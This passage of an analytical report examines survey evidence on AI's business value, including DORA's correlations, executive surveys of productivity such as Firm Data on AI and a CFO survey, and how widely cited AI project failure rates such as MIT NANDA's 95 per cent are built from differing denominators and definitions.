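Teams can respond to a growing pile of changes by checking fewer of them. In Faros's 2026 data, 31 per cent more pull requests merged without any review. Teams can also rely more on AI reviewers, as the customer-support company did when the load on each human reviewer doubled.

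Developers can also check what the software does instead of reading every line of code. Viktor Farcic, a host of the DevOps Paradox podcast, no longer understands the code of his hobby projects in detail. His agents record a video of each test, and he watches the recordings before deciding what to try by hand. That may be sensible for a hobby project, but a video of a successful payment won't show whether the code has a security hole.

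A company can also prepare to limit the harm from failures. Spotify's monthly merged changes more than doubled as developers used AI, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026). Spotify then changed its testing, its monitoring of live systems and its ability to undo releases, which are close to the practices DORA recommends. A large company therefore found its existing controls worth revising, though it's unclear from this how many failures the revisions prevented.

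### Would good teams have done well anyway?

Well-run teams may adopt AI sooner, choose better uses for it and have better results for reasons unrelated to AI. Their members may also be happier and rate everything higher, including their platform, their colleagues and AI. Since each respondent supplied all the answers, DORA has no separate record of performance to check them against.

The survey's adoption score makes this problem worse because trust in AI output is one of its three components. People at companies with good data and thorough tests will probably have better experiences with AI, and so trust it more. The survey would then show high adoption alongside good results in well-run companies, even if using AI more had not improved anything.

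DORA tries to deal with such problems by comparing people with similar roles, workplaces and processes. This works only if it has measured every important difference between them. DORA says that its results are comparisons and that it doesn't want to give "false assurances" about causes. But the same report says that the seven practices are "proven" to amplify AI's benefits, which its method can't establish.

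Respondents with higher AI adoption reported more instability, and no less burnout or friction. This counts against the idea that they simply rated everything favourably, because they should then have reported less of all three. It makes the link with instability more believable than the links with general performance, though teams that use AI heavily may also be working on newer and less stable products.

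Comparing users with non-users will not settle the question, because few developers are still non-users. DX's *AI-assisted engineering Q1 impact report* puts AI adoption among developers at 93 per cent and notes that many companies now compare regular users with light ones instead. Light users may have work that suits AI less, which would skew the comparison.

A company could get better evidence by experimenting with the practice instead of the AI tool. If it plans to introduce a new testing platform over a year, it could choose at random which teams get it first, leave everyone's AI tools unchanged, and compare failed releases and finished features between the teams that have the platform and those still waiting. This would avoid the problem that spoiled METR's second trial, because nobody would have to give up AI. Until someone does this, the case for most of DORA's practices rests on plausible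 mechanisms and modest correlations. That is enough to justify cheap changes such as smaller pull requests and written rules about AI, but a company should want stronger evidence before it spends millions on a platform mainly to improve its return on AI.

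## What executives report in representative business surveys

DORA surveyed people who build software, most of whom already use AI. Their answers can't show how much AI has changed business in general, because the survey left out firms such as a restaurant that doesn't use AI or a construction firm that pays for a chatbot nobody uses. A sample designed to represent all firms would include firms like these.

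Suppose that 70 firms in 100 use AI and 14 of them gain from it. The share that gained will be 20 per cent in a survey of AI users and 14 per cent in a survey of all firms. The first figure is more useful to a company deciding whether to buy AI, and the second to a finance ministry. Surveys that aren't designed to be representative often include too many big companies. McKinsey's 2026 survey, a common source of figures on AI and profit, had 1,719 respondents, and Benaich notes that 36 per cent of them worked at organisations with revenue above $1 billion.

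### Four surveys with the same questions

*Firm Data on AI* combines surveys of senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. Three central banks and Macquarie University ran the surveys between November 2025 and January 2026, using the same questions. For the American and British surveys, recruiters telephone executives to confirm who they are, and the executives are not paid to take part. Yotzov and colleagues consider this a strength, citing research in which up to 80 per cent of respondents to paid online surveys of such groups were impostors. The sales and employment figures from these two panels have also tracked official statistics for about a decade. That is good evidence that the panels resemble the wider economy, but not that executives can judge what AI has done for their firm.

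| | Firms using AI | No effect on employment, past three years | No effect on productivity, past three years | Average productivity gain, past three years | Expected productivity gain, next three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 78% | 89% | 91% | 0.24% | 2.3% |
| United Kingdom | 71% | 89% | 89% | 0.29% | 1.9% |
| Germany | 65% | 95% | 91% | 0.24% | 0.9% |
| Australia | 59% | 81% | 79% | 0.49% | 0.9% |
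| All four | 69% | over 90% | 89% | 0.29% | 1.4% |

Outside Australia, these figures give larger employers more weight, so 69 per cent is closer to the share of employees whose firm uses AI than to the share of firms. "AI" here also includes robots, autonomous vehicles and older kinds of machine learning. The most common use was generating text with a large language model, at 41 per cent of firms.

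Even so, the American figure of 69 per cent is surprisingly high. In the Census Bureau's long questionnaire from the same winter, the similarly weighted share of firms using AI was only 32 per cent. Yotzov and colleagues attribute such differences between surveys to what is asked, when, of which firms, and who answers. Executives who see a list of technologies may remember uses that a general question about AI would miss. But nobody has shown how much of the difference this explains, so the 69 per cent is less certain than the sample size suggests.

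### Which firms use AI more

Larger, more productive and better-paying firms are more likely to use AI. In the British data, a firm with ten times as many employees as another is about 11 percentage points more likely to use it, after adjusting for industry, pay, productivity and several other characteristics. AI use ranges from 58 per cent in hotels and restaurants to 87 per cent in professional and scientific services.

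The paper's abstract also reports that younger firms use AI more, but this holds only in the unadjusted comparison. After the same adjustments, older firms are slightly more likely to use it. The directors' age predicts AI use better than the firm's age does: firms whose directors are ten years older on average are 6 percentage points less likely to use AI. Younger firms may therefore have higher AI use mainly because younger people run them.

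Most executives hardly use AI themselves. Executives in the four countries use it for an average of about an hour and a half a week, and 28 per cent don't use it at all.

### What "no impact" refers to

Yotzov and colleagues asked how AI had affected the number of employees and the "volume of sales per employee" over the past three years. Executives could choose no impact, an effect of less than 5 per cent in either direction, or a larger one. To calculate averages, the researchers counted the smaller effects as 2.5 per cent and the larger ones as 7.5 per cent.

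In the abstract of the paper's first version, from February 2026, Yotzov and colleagues wrote that over 80 per cent of firms reported no impact "on either employment or productivity". In the March revision, the figure is nine in ten. The two figures may describe much the same answers. If 11 per cent of firms report an effect on productivity and a little under 10 per cent report one on employment, the share reporting neither must lie between about 80 and 89 per cent, depending on how many report both. This is only a possible reconciliation, because the revised paper doesn't explain the change. The older figure is still in circulation, for example in a Chinese news article from July by Gao (2026), *千亿美元砸向AI为何未能提升生产率*.

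Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026) is a misleading headline because the figure includes firms that don't use AI, which make up about three in ten. If all of those firms answered "no impact", then so did 58 of the 69 firms in every 100 that do use AI, or 84 per cent. That leaves only about one AI user in six reporting an effect on productivity.

A government survey in New Zealand found productivity gains to be much more common. Nearly 10,000 businesses took part, 52 per cent of them used AI, and almost 60 per cent of those users said it had raised worker productivity, according to Xinhua's *New Zealand businesses report productivity gains from AI* (2026). That is about 31 per cent of all the businesses surveyed, nearly three times the 11 per cent in *Firm Data on AI* that reported any effect, so the difference is only partly due to the 60 per cent figure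 leaving out non-users. The New Zealand results are also more recent, and respondents may have taken "worker productivity" to include faster reports or shorter meetings, whereas sales per employee rise only if the firm sells more or employs fewer people. The two surveys' results are much closer on jobs, since nearly 90 per cent of the New Zealand users reported no change in employment.

### The CFO survey

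*Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) tests how much the wording matters by asking the same executives about both output and revenue. The survey covered 734 financial executives in the United States, mostly chief financial officers, around the end of 2025. Most belong to a panel run by Duke University and two Federal Reserve banks. The sample includes all major industries but doesn't match the economy exactly, so the researchers reweight it by industry and firm size when they estimate national totals. The reweighting hardly changes the average productivity gains.

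About 59 per cent of the firms had spent money on AI in 2025, and 85 per cent expected to in 2026. The sums are mostly small. The median firm with fewer than 500 employees planned to spend $12,500 in 2026, or $357 per employee, and the median larger firm $300,000, or $258 per employee. Subscriptions, services and training made up 65 per cent of AI spending at smaller firms and 54 per cent at larger ones. Most of the rest went on internal development and hardware. Baslandze and colleagues contrast this with the 1990s, when firms bought large amounts of computer equipment and software. Firms can now pay for AI monthly, which makes it easier to start using it and perhaps easier to do so without changing anything else.

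### Perceived productivity and revenue

The survey measures productivity in two ways. Executives first estimate how much AI has changed output per worker. They also estimate its effects on revenue and employment, from which the researchers calculate:

change in revenue per worker = change in revenue − change in employment

For example, if AI raised revenue by 1 per cent and cut employment by 0.5 per cent, revenue per worker rose by about 1.5 per cent.

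| Average change due to AI | 2025 | Expected for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Output per worker, as executives perceive it | +1.8% | +3.0% |
| Revenue per worker, calculated from their answers | +0.6% | +1.8% |

Executives therefore perceived a gain three times as large as their own revenue and employment estimates implied. Both rows are executives' opinions about what AI caused, and nobody checked them against the firms' accounts.

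In the March version of the paper, Baslandze and colleagues report that the median firm had no gain in 2025 on either measure. On the revenue measure, even the firm at the 75th percentile had none. The average gain of 0.6 per cent came from a minority of firms with gains of several per cent. This fits *Firm Data on AI* well, because its productivity question was about sales. If the question had been about output, probably fewer than nine in ten executives would have answered "no impact".

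Finance had the largest revenue-based gain in 2025, at about 0.8 per cent, compared with roughly 0.4 per cent in manufacturing, construction and low-skill services such as retail and transport. For 2026, executives in finance and high-skill services expected gains of more than 2 per cent. Larger firms expected 2.41 per cent and smaller ones 1.62 per cent. The paper calls these two figures medians, but they are almost certainly averages, because together they reproduce the overall average of 1.8 per cent. Nearly all of the difference comes from jobs, since larger firms expected AI to reduce their workforce by 0.7 per cent, while smaller firms expected a very slight increase. Larger firms therefore don't seem to expect AI to bring in proportionally more revenue than smaller firms do.

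Firms' gains also varied with what they wanted from AI. Those that gave high priority to more efficient production perceived gains in output per worker 1.1 points larger in 2025, but their revenue per worker rose no faster. Prioritising new or better products went with revenue-based gains about 0.8 points larger, as did prioritising reaching customers. A revenue measure favours firms that use AI to sell more, and these motives explain little of the variation between firms. Still, the efficiency result looks very much like the gap between individual and organisational gains, in which faster work doesn't yet show up in sales.

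### Is the revenue only late?

Baslandze and colleagues think the gap between perceived productivity and revenue probably exists because revenue gains take time to appear, as in the productivity J-curve, and because revenue doesn't yet capture quality improvements. In support, they point out that the output gain perceived for 2025 is close to the revenue gain expected for 2026 in all four groups of industries.

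This match shows only that executives expect revenue to catch up, because the same executives gave both answers in the same survey. Other explanations are also possible. An accounts team that closes the books three days early has become more productive, but the firm's customers don't pay more as a result. Competition may force a firm to pass its savings on through lower prices. Executives may also overestimate output, as the developers in METR's first trial overestimated their speed. If revenue is only delayed, it would catch up in the 2026 accounts, but under the other explanations it might never do so.

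### Three readings of "no impact"

#### No gain

Executives who report no impact from AI may be right. That is the obvious explanation when a firm doesn't use AI, and a likely one for many firms that barely use it. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) concludes that most American firms use AI lightly or not at all, that its effects on national productivity have been small so far, and that the recent pickup in productivity probably reflects factors that predate generative AI. However, national statistics would hardly show an average gain of 0.29 per cent over three years, which is only about 0.1 per cent a year.

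#### A gain too small to notice

American employees in a companion survey to *Firm Data on AI* used AI at work for about 1.8 hours a week on average. If AI had cut the time those tasks took by a fifth, to 1.8 hours, it would have saved each employee about 27 minutes a week, or 1.1 per cent of a 40-hour week. Sales would rise by less than that unless staff turned all the saved time into something customers buy. A firm's sales can move by 10 per cent in a year because of a new competitor or a lost contract, so no executive could detect a gain of half a per cent from AI.

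Small gains that executives didn't notice could still raise the average. If each of the 89 per cent of firms reporting no impact had gained 0.5 per cent, the average gain would be about 0.7 per cent instead of 0.29 per cent. But a 10 per cent gain in sales per employee would be hard to miss, so the survey is fairly strong evidence against large gains at most firms by the end of 2025 and weak evidence against small ones.

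#### A gain not yet realised

Executives expect AI to raise productivity about five times as much over the next three years as it did over the past three, and to cut employment by 0.7 per cent. Electric motors and computers were also slow to raise productivity, which gives some support to the expected acceleration. Gao quotes Nicholas Bloom, who co-wrote *Firm Data on AI*, as saying that such technologies had almost no effect on the wider economy in their first five years.

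But 60 per cent of firms expect no effect on productivity in the next three years either. The usual explanation for a delay is also that firms must first make complementary investments, and AI budgets of a few hundred dollars per employee show little sign of these. Those budgets include training but may leave out the hours staff spend reorganising their work, so firms could be investing more than they appear to. Expectations alone are poor evidence, since people who have just bought a technology tend to expect it to work.

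The most plausible mixture is that light users and non-users have gained nothing, many other users have gained a little, and delay accounts for an unknown share of the rest. Two kinds of evidence could separate the readings:

| Reading | Accounts of AI users compared with those of similar non-users | The same firms in later years |
|---|---|---|
| No gain | No difference, even in a very large sample | Reported effects stay near zero and expectations fall |
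| Too small to notice | A small, steady difference | Executives still answer "no impact" |
| Not yet realised | Little difference at first, then a growing one | Gains appear first among early adopters and firms that reorganised |

The comparison of accounts would need about 6,300 AI users and 6,300 non-users to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 1 per cent effect, if growth in sales per employee varied between firms with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. It would also need to allow for AI users often being more productive to begin with. *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity* (Colajanni, 2026) uses measured productivity instead of executives' opinions and finds higher productivity where European businesses use more AI, especially for image recognition and automating processes. This result could also reflect productive businesses buying more AI. The paper comes from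 Eurochambres, which lobbies for chambers of commerce.

### Later waves

The British survey had already asked about AI between February and April 2025. From then to the following winter, the share of firms using AI rose from 61 to 71 per cent, and the productivity gain they expected over three years rose from 1.5 to 1.9 per cent. These growing expectations count slightly against the idea that firms had tried AI and given up on it.

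Yotzov and colleagues planned another wave for May to July 2026 that would add Canada, Mexico, South Africa and South Korea, but they do not appear to have published new results by early December. In an early 2026 follow-up to the CFO survey, about half of the executives expected AI to cause no job losses at their company in either 2026 or 2028. The follow-up did not repeat the questions on revenue and output, so it is still unknown whether revenue caught up in 2026, as those executives expected.

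## Where the failure rates for AI projects come from

The most quoted figure about AI in business comes from a small study that counted something much narrower than return. *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025) said that 95 per cent of organisations were getting "zero return" on $30–40 billion of spending on generative AI. The figure's resemblance to the results in *Firm Data on AI* is mostly a coincidence. In those representative surveys, nine in ten executives reported no effect on productivity when asked a standard question about their own firms.

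Challapally and colleagues wrote the report for Project NANDA, which grew out of the MIT Media Lab. Between January and June 2025, they interviewed representatives of 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences, and reviewed more than 300 AI initiatives that companies had announced publicly.

The MIT report gives 5 per cent as the share of organisations that get any return, of pilots that earn millions, of custom tools that reach production, and of large companies with AI built into their work at scale. These shares could all be the same only by chance. Journalists then chose different ones to report. Virtualization Review's *MIT Report Finds Most AI Business Investments Fail, Reveals 'GenAI Divide'* reports that 95 per cent of organisations see no return, while Estrada (2025), in *MIT report*, says that 95 per cent of pilots fail.

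### Five, eight or 25 per cent

The closest thing to evidence for the 95 per cent is a chart of how many organisations reached each stage with two kinds of tool:

| Stage | General-purpose tools such as ChatGPT | Custom or specialised tools |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated | 80% | 60% |
| Piloted | 50% | 20% |
| Successfully implemented | 40% | 5% |

So of every 100 organisations, 60 evaluated a custom tool, 20 ran a pilot and five put the tool into production. The success rate depends on which of these groups we divide by:

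| Five successes out of | Success rate | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 organisations | 5% | 95% |
| The 60 that evaluated a custom tool | 8% | 92% |
| The 20 that piloted one | 25% | 75% |

The 95 "failures" include 40 organisations that never looked at a custom tool and 40 that looked at one but decided, perhaps rightly, against a pilot. The other 15 tried a tool but had not put it into production, and some of their pilots may still have been running. On these numbers, the headline failure rate for pilots should have been 75 per cent, or 15 of the 20 organisations that ran one.

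Challapally and colleagues also use different denominators for the two kinds of tool. They report a success rate of about 83 per cent for general-purpose chatbots, which is roughly the 40 successes divided by the 50 pilots. For custom tools, they divide by all organisations and get 5 per cent. Dividing by pilots in both cases gives about 80 per cent for chatbots and 25 per cent for custom tools. Custom tools still do much worse, but the difference is about threefold instead of sixteenfold.

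### What counted as success

The chart counted a custom tool as a success if users or executives had said it caused a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit. A tool that raised productivity without raising profit could count as a success, and one with a small but real benefit could count as a failure. Neither case fits the claim of zero return. The appendix defines success as deployment beyond the pilot with measurable results, and the authors say they measured returns six months after the pilot. They also report that large companies took nine months or longer to go from pilot to full implementation, so six months may have been too soon to judge many of those companies' projects.

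The headline also leaves out most of the AI that people in these organisations were using. Forty per cent of organisations had successfully implemented a general-purpose tool, and employees at more than 90 per cent of companies regularly used personal AI accounts for work. Challapally and colleagues argue that such tools mainly help individuals and have no visible effect on profits. That may be right, but it doesn't mean that the organisation gets nothing.

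The sample is very small for such a precise figure. Challapally and colleagues say the numbers in the chart come from individual interviews. If they used all 52 interviews, 5 per cent is two or three organisations. Three successes in a random sample of 52 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 to 16 per cent, and this sample wasn't random. The interviewers asked whether each organisation had seen a measurable return from any use of generative AI, but the report doesn't include a count of the answers, which would have tested the headline directly.

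Another widely repeated finding, that buying AI tools works twice as well as building them, has a similar problem. Challapally and colleagues write that tools from outside partners reached deployment about 67 per cent of the time and internal ones about 33 per cent. The overall success rate for those tools would then have to lie between 33 and 67 per cent, so it couldn't be 5 per cent, or even 25 per cent. Their table of the result is headed "% of Deployments", which suggests that 67 per cent is the share of deployed tools that came from outside, rather than the success rate of outside tools. Challapally and colleagues do warn that companies that buy may differ in other ways from companies that build.

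### The critics and the authors' interest

Kevin Werbach, a professor at the Wharton School, read MIT NANDA's report several times and couldn't find where the 95 per cent figure came from. Raynovich's *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* quotes Werbach's objection that an "unsuccessful" tool in the report's chart is not one with zero returns, and his call for NANDA to publish its data or retract the report. The report's text supports these criticisms.

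Raynovich also makes a weaker argument, that 95 per cent of companies can't be failing if some of the largest are succeeding. Raynovich bases this on a database of more than 130 companies that describe gains from AI, kept by Futuriom, Raynovich's research firm. But 5 per cent of all companies would easily be enough to fill the database. Raynovich admits that the database favours successes, and its entries rely on what companies have chosen to make public.

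Both critics and authors have something to sell. NANDA (Networked Agents and Decentralized Architecture) develops infrastructure that lets AI agents find and work with one another. Challapally and colleagues conclude that most AI tools fail because they don't learn from feedback or remember context. They recommend agents that do, name NANDA among the frameworks that will determine which vendors succeed, and warn buyers that they are running out of time to choose. Their explanation could still be right. Developers in METR's first trial also complained that the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about their projects. But readers should want better evidence for the explanation because the people offering it are also developing infrastructure for AI agents.

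The data support a more modest conclusion, that by mid-2025 about 40 per cent of organisations in a small sample had put general-purpose chatbots to use and few had got a custom AI tool into production. Challapally and colleagues call the figures only "directionally accurate" and list many of these limits themselves, but the headline doesn't mention them.

### Three success rates in one McKinsey survey

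McKinsey's 2026 survey is larger and much better documented, but readers can still get very different success rates from it, depending on the measure they use. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports answers from 1,719 people in 97 countries, collected in May and June. Eighty per cent said AI had improved their own productivity, 37 per cent attributed at least some of their organisation's EBIT to AI, and about 6 per cent met McKinsey's standard for an "AI high performer", which requires attributing at least 5 per cent of EBIT to AI and describing its value as significant.

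A vendor could describe the same survey as showing 80 per cent success and a sceptic as showing 94 per cent failure, both quoting its figures correctly.

The fall from 80 to 37 per cent fits the gap between individual and organisational gains, but the two questions went to somewhat different people. McKinsey asked about personal productivity only of the 1,490 respondents who used AI in their own role. Of these, 72 per cent were executives or senior managers and only 13 per cent were staff who don't manage others, so the 80 per cent mainly reflects what senior people think AI has done for their own work. People in every role gave similar answers, so the high share of senior people probably doesn't change the figure much, but nobody measured whether any of them had become faster.

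The 37 per cent figure is also based on opinion. McKinsey surveyed people at all levels, many of whom cannot separate AI's effect on profit from everything else that affected it that year. Some costs may have fallen without anyone noticing a change in total profit. About 41 per cent of respondents whose organisations used AI in supply chain management said it had lowered costs there.

Companies with thin profit margins can meet the threshold for high performers more easily. Suppose two companies each have sales of $1 billion, and AI adds $3 million to the profit of each. The first has an EBIT of $100 million, so AI accounts for 3 per cent of it and the company falls short. The second, a supermarket chain, has an EBIT of $20 million, so AI accounts for 15 per cent and the company passes easily.

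The 37 and 6 per cent figures have changed little since 2025, but the share of respondents whose organisations are expanding AI across the business rose from 38 to 44 per cent. The comparison between years is more useful than either figure alone, because McKinsey used much the same definitions in both.

### Do high performers succeed because of their practices?

McKinsey compared 92 high performers with 1,429 other respondents whose organisations used AI. Nearly three-quarters of the high performers said their organisations had fundamentally redesigned workflows because of AI, compared with a quarter of the others. The high performers were twice as likely to report that senior leaders were committed to AI and that the organisation had a process for measuring its effects, and more likely to spend over 15 per cent of their technology budget on AI. Tinkoff and colleagues present these practices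 as a path for other companies to follow.

Several of these practices could easily be results of success. A company that earns a good return on AI has a reason to spend more on it, and leaders like to be seen supporting what works. High performers were also about three times as likely to say that costs had limited their use of coding agents. That limit is a result of using expensive tools heavily, not a practice to copy, and the larger budgets may have the same cause.

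A company counts as a high performer only if someone attributes at least 5 per cent of its EBIT to AI, which is difficult without a process for measuring what AI does. Two companies might gain equally, but only the one that measured its gain would know to report it. Comparing high performers with other companies therefore can't show whether measuring AI's effects increases them.

Workflow redesign is the most convincing item on the list. The history of electric motors and computers gives independent reason to expect it to matter, and a company usually has to redesign its work before it can benefit from doing so. But most organisations in the survey that had redesigned workflows still missed McKinsey's standard for high performers. Three-quarters of the 92 high performers had done so, as had a quarter of the other 1,429 respondents' organisations, which makes about 425 in all. About 16 per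 cent of those 425 were high performers, compared with about 2 per cent of those that hadn't redesigned workflows.

McKinsey could test this further using the 552 people who answered the survey in both 2025 and 2026. Among those who were not high performers in 2025, it could check whether the ones who reported redesigning workflows that year were more likely to become high performers later. The numbers would be small, because 6 per cent of 552 is only 33 people, but the redesign would at least come before the result. Tinkoff and colleagues mention these repeat respondents only as a check on their year-to-year comparisons. McKinsey also sells advice on this kind of reorganisation, so it has less reason than most to look for evidence against the practice.

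Gartner, a research and advisory firm, avoids one of these problems by defining high performers according to what they do. A reprint by the IT company Clover Infotech describes them as companies that constantly track returns on AI, manage their projects as a portfolio, and move money away from disappointing projects or stop them. These companies reported positive returns on 81 per cent of their AI initiatives. The survey had 1,303 respondents and ran from January to April 2026, according to the news site IT-Online.

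Stopping weak projects can raise the success rate without producing more successes. Suppose a company has 100 projects and 50 make a positive return. If it stops 38 of the others and no longer counts them, its success rate rises from 50 to 81 per cent. Stopping them saves money, which is a good reason to do it, but it doesn't improve the remaining projects. TechInformed points out that Gartner's public release also doesn't define a positive return or establish that the practices caused it.

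### Abandoned projects and missed expectations

Other surveys count projects that companies have dropped. S&P Global (2025) surveyed 1,006 IT and business professionals in North America and Europe and found that 42 per cent of companies had abandoned most of their AI initiatives before production, up from 17 per cent a year earlier. On average, organisations scrapped 46 per cent of projects between the first proof of concept and broad adoption.

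That average gives each organisation equal weight, so it can differ a lot from the share of all projects that failed. If one company scraps nine of its ten projects and another scraps two of 100, the average is 46 per cent, but together they have scrapped only 10 per cent of their projects.

A company can also abandon most of its AI projects and still get a good return. It might try ten ideas at $50,000 each, drop nine of them and save $2 million a year with the tenth. In the S&P Global survey, 76 per cent of respondents reported a positive effect on revenue growth and 74 per cent on managing costs. Both shares were down five percentage points from the previous year, and 46 per cent of those whose organisations had invested in generative AI reported no strong benefit for any business objective. (This is a different 46 per cent from the share of scrapped projects.) The rise in abandonment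 from 17 to 42 per cent is still a bad sign, because both figures come from the same survey, repeated. S&P Global thinks companies were rushing their projects.

Bain, another consulting firm, compares results with what companies hoped for. Its October 2026 research on 951 companies found that they achieved only 38 per cent of the value they expected from AI, according to *AI Business Value Capture Sits at 38%, Bain Finds* (Blake, 2026). The remaining 62 per cent, which Blake describes as lost, existed only in business plans, so companies could raise the 38 per cent just by promising less. A project that costs $2 million and brings in $3.8 million makes a good profit, even if someone promised the board $10 million.

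Blake also reports a Gartner survey of 782 managers of IT infrastructure and operations, in which 28 per cent of AI projects fully met expectations for their return and 20 per cent failed outright. The other 52 per cent fell in between. Counting those projects as failures raises the failure rate from 20 to 72 per cent.

### How Gartner's 3 per cent changed in the retelling

Gartner's most quoted figure of 2026 also concerns expectations. *Three actions HR must take to realise growth from AI* (Gibson, 2026) reported Gartner's October announcement that 97 per cent of organisations could not achieve their desired cost savings through productivity alone. A company that aimed to cut costs by 10 per cent and managed 8 would be among the 97 per cent. A company that reached its target by combining faster work with a cheaper supplier might be too.

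The remaining 3 per cent soon acquired other meanings:

| Where it appeared | What 3 per cent of organisations or projects did |
|---|---|
| Gibson's account of the announcement | Achieved the cost savings they wanted through productivity alone |
| Headline of Kelly (2026), in *‘Organizations will not generate cost savings from AI at this point’* | Recorded any cost savings with AI |
| TechSpot's *Gartner says only 3% of organizations are getting AI cost savings* | Exceeded their targets for cost savings |

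Stoller (2026) wrote a month later in *Why HR may be the bottleneck and the fix* that 3 per cent of big companies' AI projects have reported cost savings or new revenue. This figure may come from a different study, but anyone who had seen the October headlines would probably take it as confirmation.

Gartner gave sample sizes for other findings in the announcement. Of the 297 heads of human resources it surveyed, 78 per cent said leaders had no shared view of where AI creates value. The 1,865 employees it surveyed put only 21 per cent of the time AI freed up into more innovative work. Gibson's account gives no sample size for the 3 per cent figure, so readers can't tell how many companies it represents.

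The Gartner analyst CV Viverito went further and said that organisations "will not generate cost savings from AI at this point". The 3 per cent are counterexamples, as are the many McKinsey respondents who reported lower costs in particular departments. Gartner made the announcement at a conference for human resources leaders, who would probably welcome its recommendation that their departments take the lead on AI.

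### Surveys with favourable results

In some surveys, most respondents report success. In a 2025 study by the Wharton School, about three-quarters of roughly 800 senior decision-makers at large American companies reported a positive return on generative AI. This need not contradict NANDA's chart. A leader whose staff save time with ChatGPT can reasonably report a positive return, even if the chart would show that the company lacks a successful custom tool.

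PYMNTS's *The Enterprise AI Payback Curve*, published in August 2026, is more favourable still. It surveyed 60 technology executives at American companies with at least $1 billion in revenue. In each of three industry groups, between 90 and 100 per cent rated their return over the past year as positive, but only 5 to 10 per cent said the investment had fully paid off. If the groups were of similar size, each had about 20 executives, and 5 per cent of a group was one person.

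Both answers could be true. A system that cost $10 million to build and brings in $2 million a year after running costs has a positive result every year, but takes five years to pay for itself. The executives were also their companies' main decision-makers on AI, so they were judging the results of their own decisions.

TechSpot reports that 56 per cent of the 4,454 chief executives who answered a PwC survey, published in January 2026, had seen neither lower costs nor higher revenue from AI. Boston Consulting Group's 2025 survey of about 1,250 executives found that 5 per cent of companies were getting value from AI at scale and 60 per cent were getting little or none. This 5 per cent should not be taken as support for NANDA's, because it leaves out the 35 per cent of companies that had made some progress and concerns AI as a whole instead of custom tools.

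The table lists the main figures as success rates, so the S&P Global figure is the share of projects that companies did not scrap.

| Publisher and date | Sample and respondents | Unit counted | Definition of success | Result | Publisher's interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P Global, May 2025 | 1,006 IT and business professionals | AI projects, averaged by organisation | Not scrapped before broad adoption | 54% | Sells research and data |
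| NANDA (Challapally and colleagues), July 2025 | 52 interviews, 153 survey responses, over 300 public initiatives | Organisations | Custom tool with a marked, lasting effect on productivity or profit | 5% | Develops infrastructure for AI agents |
| Boston Consulting Group, 2025 | About 1,250 executives | Companies | Value from AI at scale | 5% | Sells AI consulting |
| Wharton, 2025 | About 800 senior decision-makers at large US companies | Respondents | Positive return, in their opinion | About 75% | Teaches AI courses to executives |
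| PwC, January 2026 | 4,454 chief executives | Companies | Any lower cost or higher revenue | At most 44% | Sells AI consulting |
| McKinsey (Tinkoff and colleagues), August 2026 | 1,719 people at all levels | Respondents | Some effect on EBIT | 37% | Sells AI consulting |
| The same survey | The same people | Respondents | At least 5% of EBIT and "significant" value | About 6% | The same |
| PYMNTS, August 2026 | 60 technology executives at large US companies | Companies | Positive return over the past year | 90–100% | Uses its reports to collect contacts for marketing |
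| The same survey | The same people | Companies | Investment fully paid off | 5–10% | The same |
| Gartner, October 2026 | Not stated | Organisations | Desired cost savings through productivity alone | 3% | Sells advice to executives |
| Bain, October 2026 | 951 companies | Expected value | Companies' own expectations | 38% of the value | Sells AI consulting |

The lowest success rates come from demanding definitions of success, such as a full payback or a large share of profit, and the highest come from asking the people responsible whether their projects are going well. Differences in definition explain far more of the range from 3 to 100 per cent than differences between the companies do. Nearly all the publishers also gain from either result, because a low success rate suggests that companies need help and a high one suggests that they should spend more.

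### Forecasts that look like results

Surveys often mix questions about the past year with questions about the next one. The two kinds of answer look the same in a headline but can differ widely. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32 per cent of respondents at organisations using AI expected it to reduce their workforce within a year. In 2026, only 14 per cent said that it had, yet the share expecting a reduction in the coming year rose to 39 per cent.

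An article that quoted the 32 per cent as evidence of AI's effect on jobs would therefore have been wrong by a factor of more than two. In the PYMNTS survey, at least half of the companies in each industry said full payback would take five to six years. That figure calls for the same caution, because large language models have been on general sale for less time than that and nobody has yet observed a payback over that period.

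Forecasts by research firms rest on even less evidence than a survey of expectations. In the same week as its 3 per cent figure, Gartner (2026) predicted that by 2029 companies will rehire 30 per cent of the employees they dismissed and replaced with AI, often at higher cost. The prediction may turn out to be true, but it doesn't show that any company has regretted a dismissal so far.

### Questions to ask about a failure rate

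A few questions are enough to interpret most of these figures:

- What does the rate count? It could be organisations, projects, tools, survey respondents or dollars of expected value.
- Does the total include organisations that never tried AI, or projects that nobody took beyond an idea?
- What did a project have to achieve to count as a success, and who decided whether it had?
- How long after the start did anyone check?
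- Has this already happened, or does someone expect it to?
- How often do similar projects without AI fail?

Published surveys are weakest on the last question. Companies also abandon plenty of ordinary software projects, and many others finish late or do less than promised. If only a quarter of a company's ordinary software pilots reach production, a rate of 25 per cent for custom AI tools reflects the company's pilots in general rather than anything specific to AI. None of the rates in the table comes with a matching rate for ordinary IT projects. The claim that 80 per cent of AI projects fail, which a RAND study made famous, does usually come with a comparison, but that comparison depends on the reliability of both estimates.

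A fair comparison would match AI projects with ordinary software projects of similar size that started at the same companies in the same year, and judge both by the same standard after the same length of time. Size matters because AI pilots can be very cheap, and a company will drop a chatbot experiment that took two people a month far more readily than a new payroll system. A higher failure rate for AI might therefore only mean that companies use it to try more things.

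Few companies have enough projects to make this comparison alone. If ordinary projects succeeded half the time and AI projects a quarter of the time, a company would need nearly 60 of each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. A consulting firm with hundreds of clients has records of both kinds of project and could publish both rates.

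## Interviews and case reports: why rollouts stall, fail or recover

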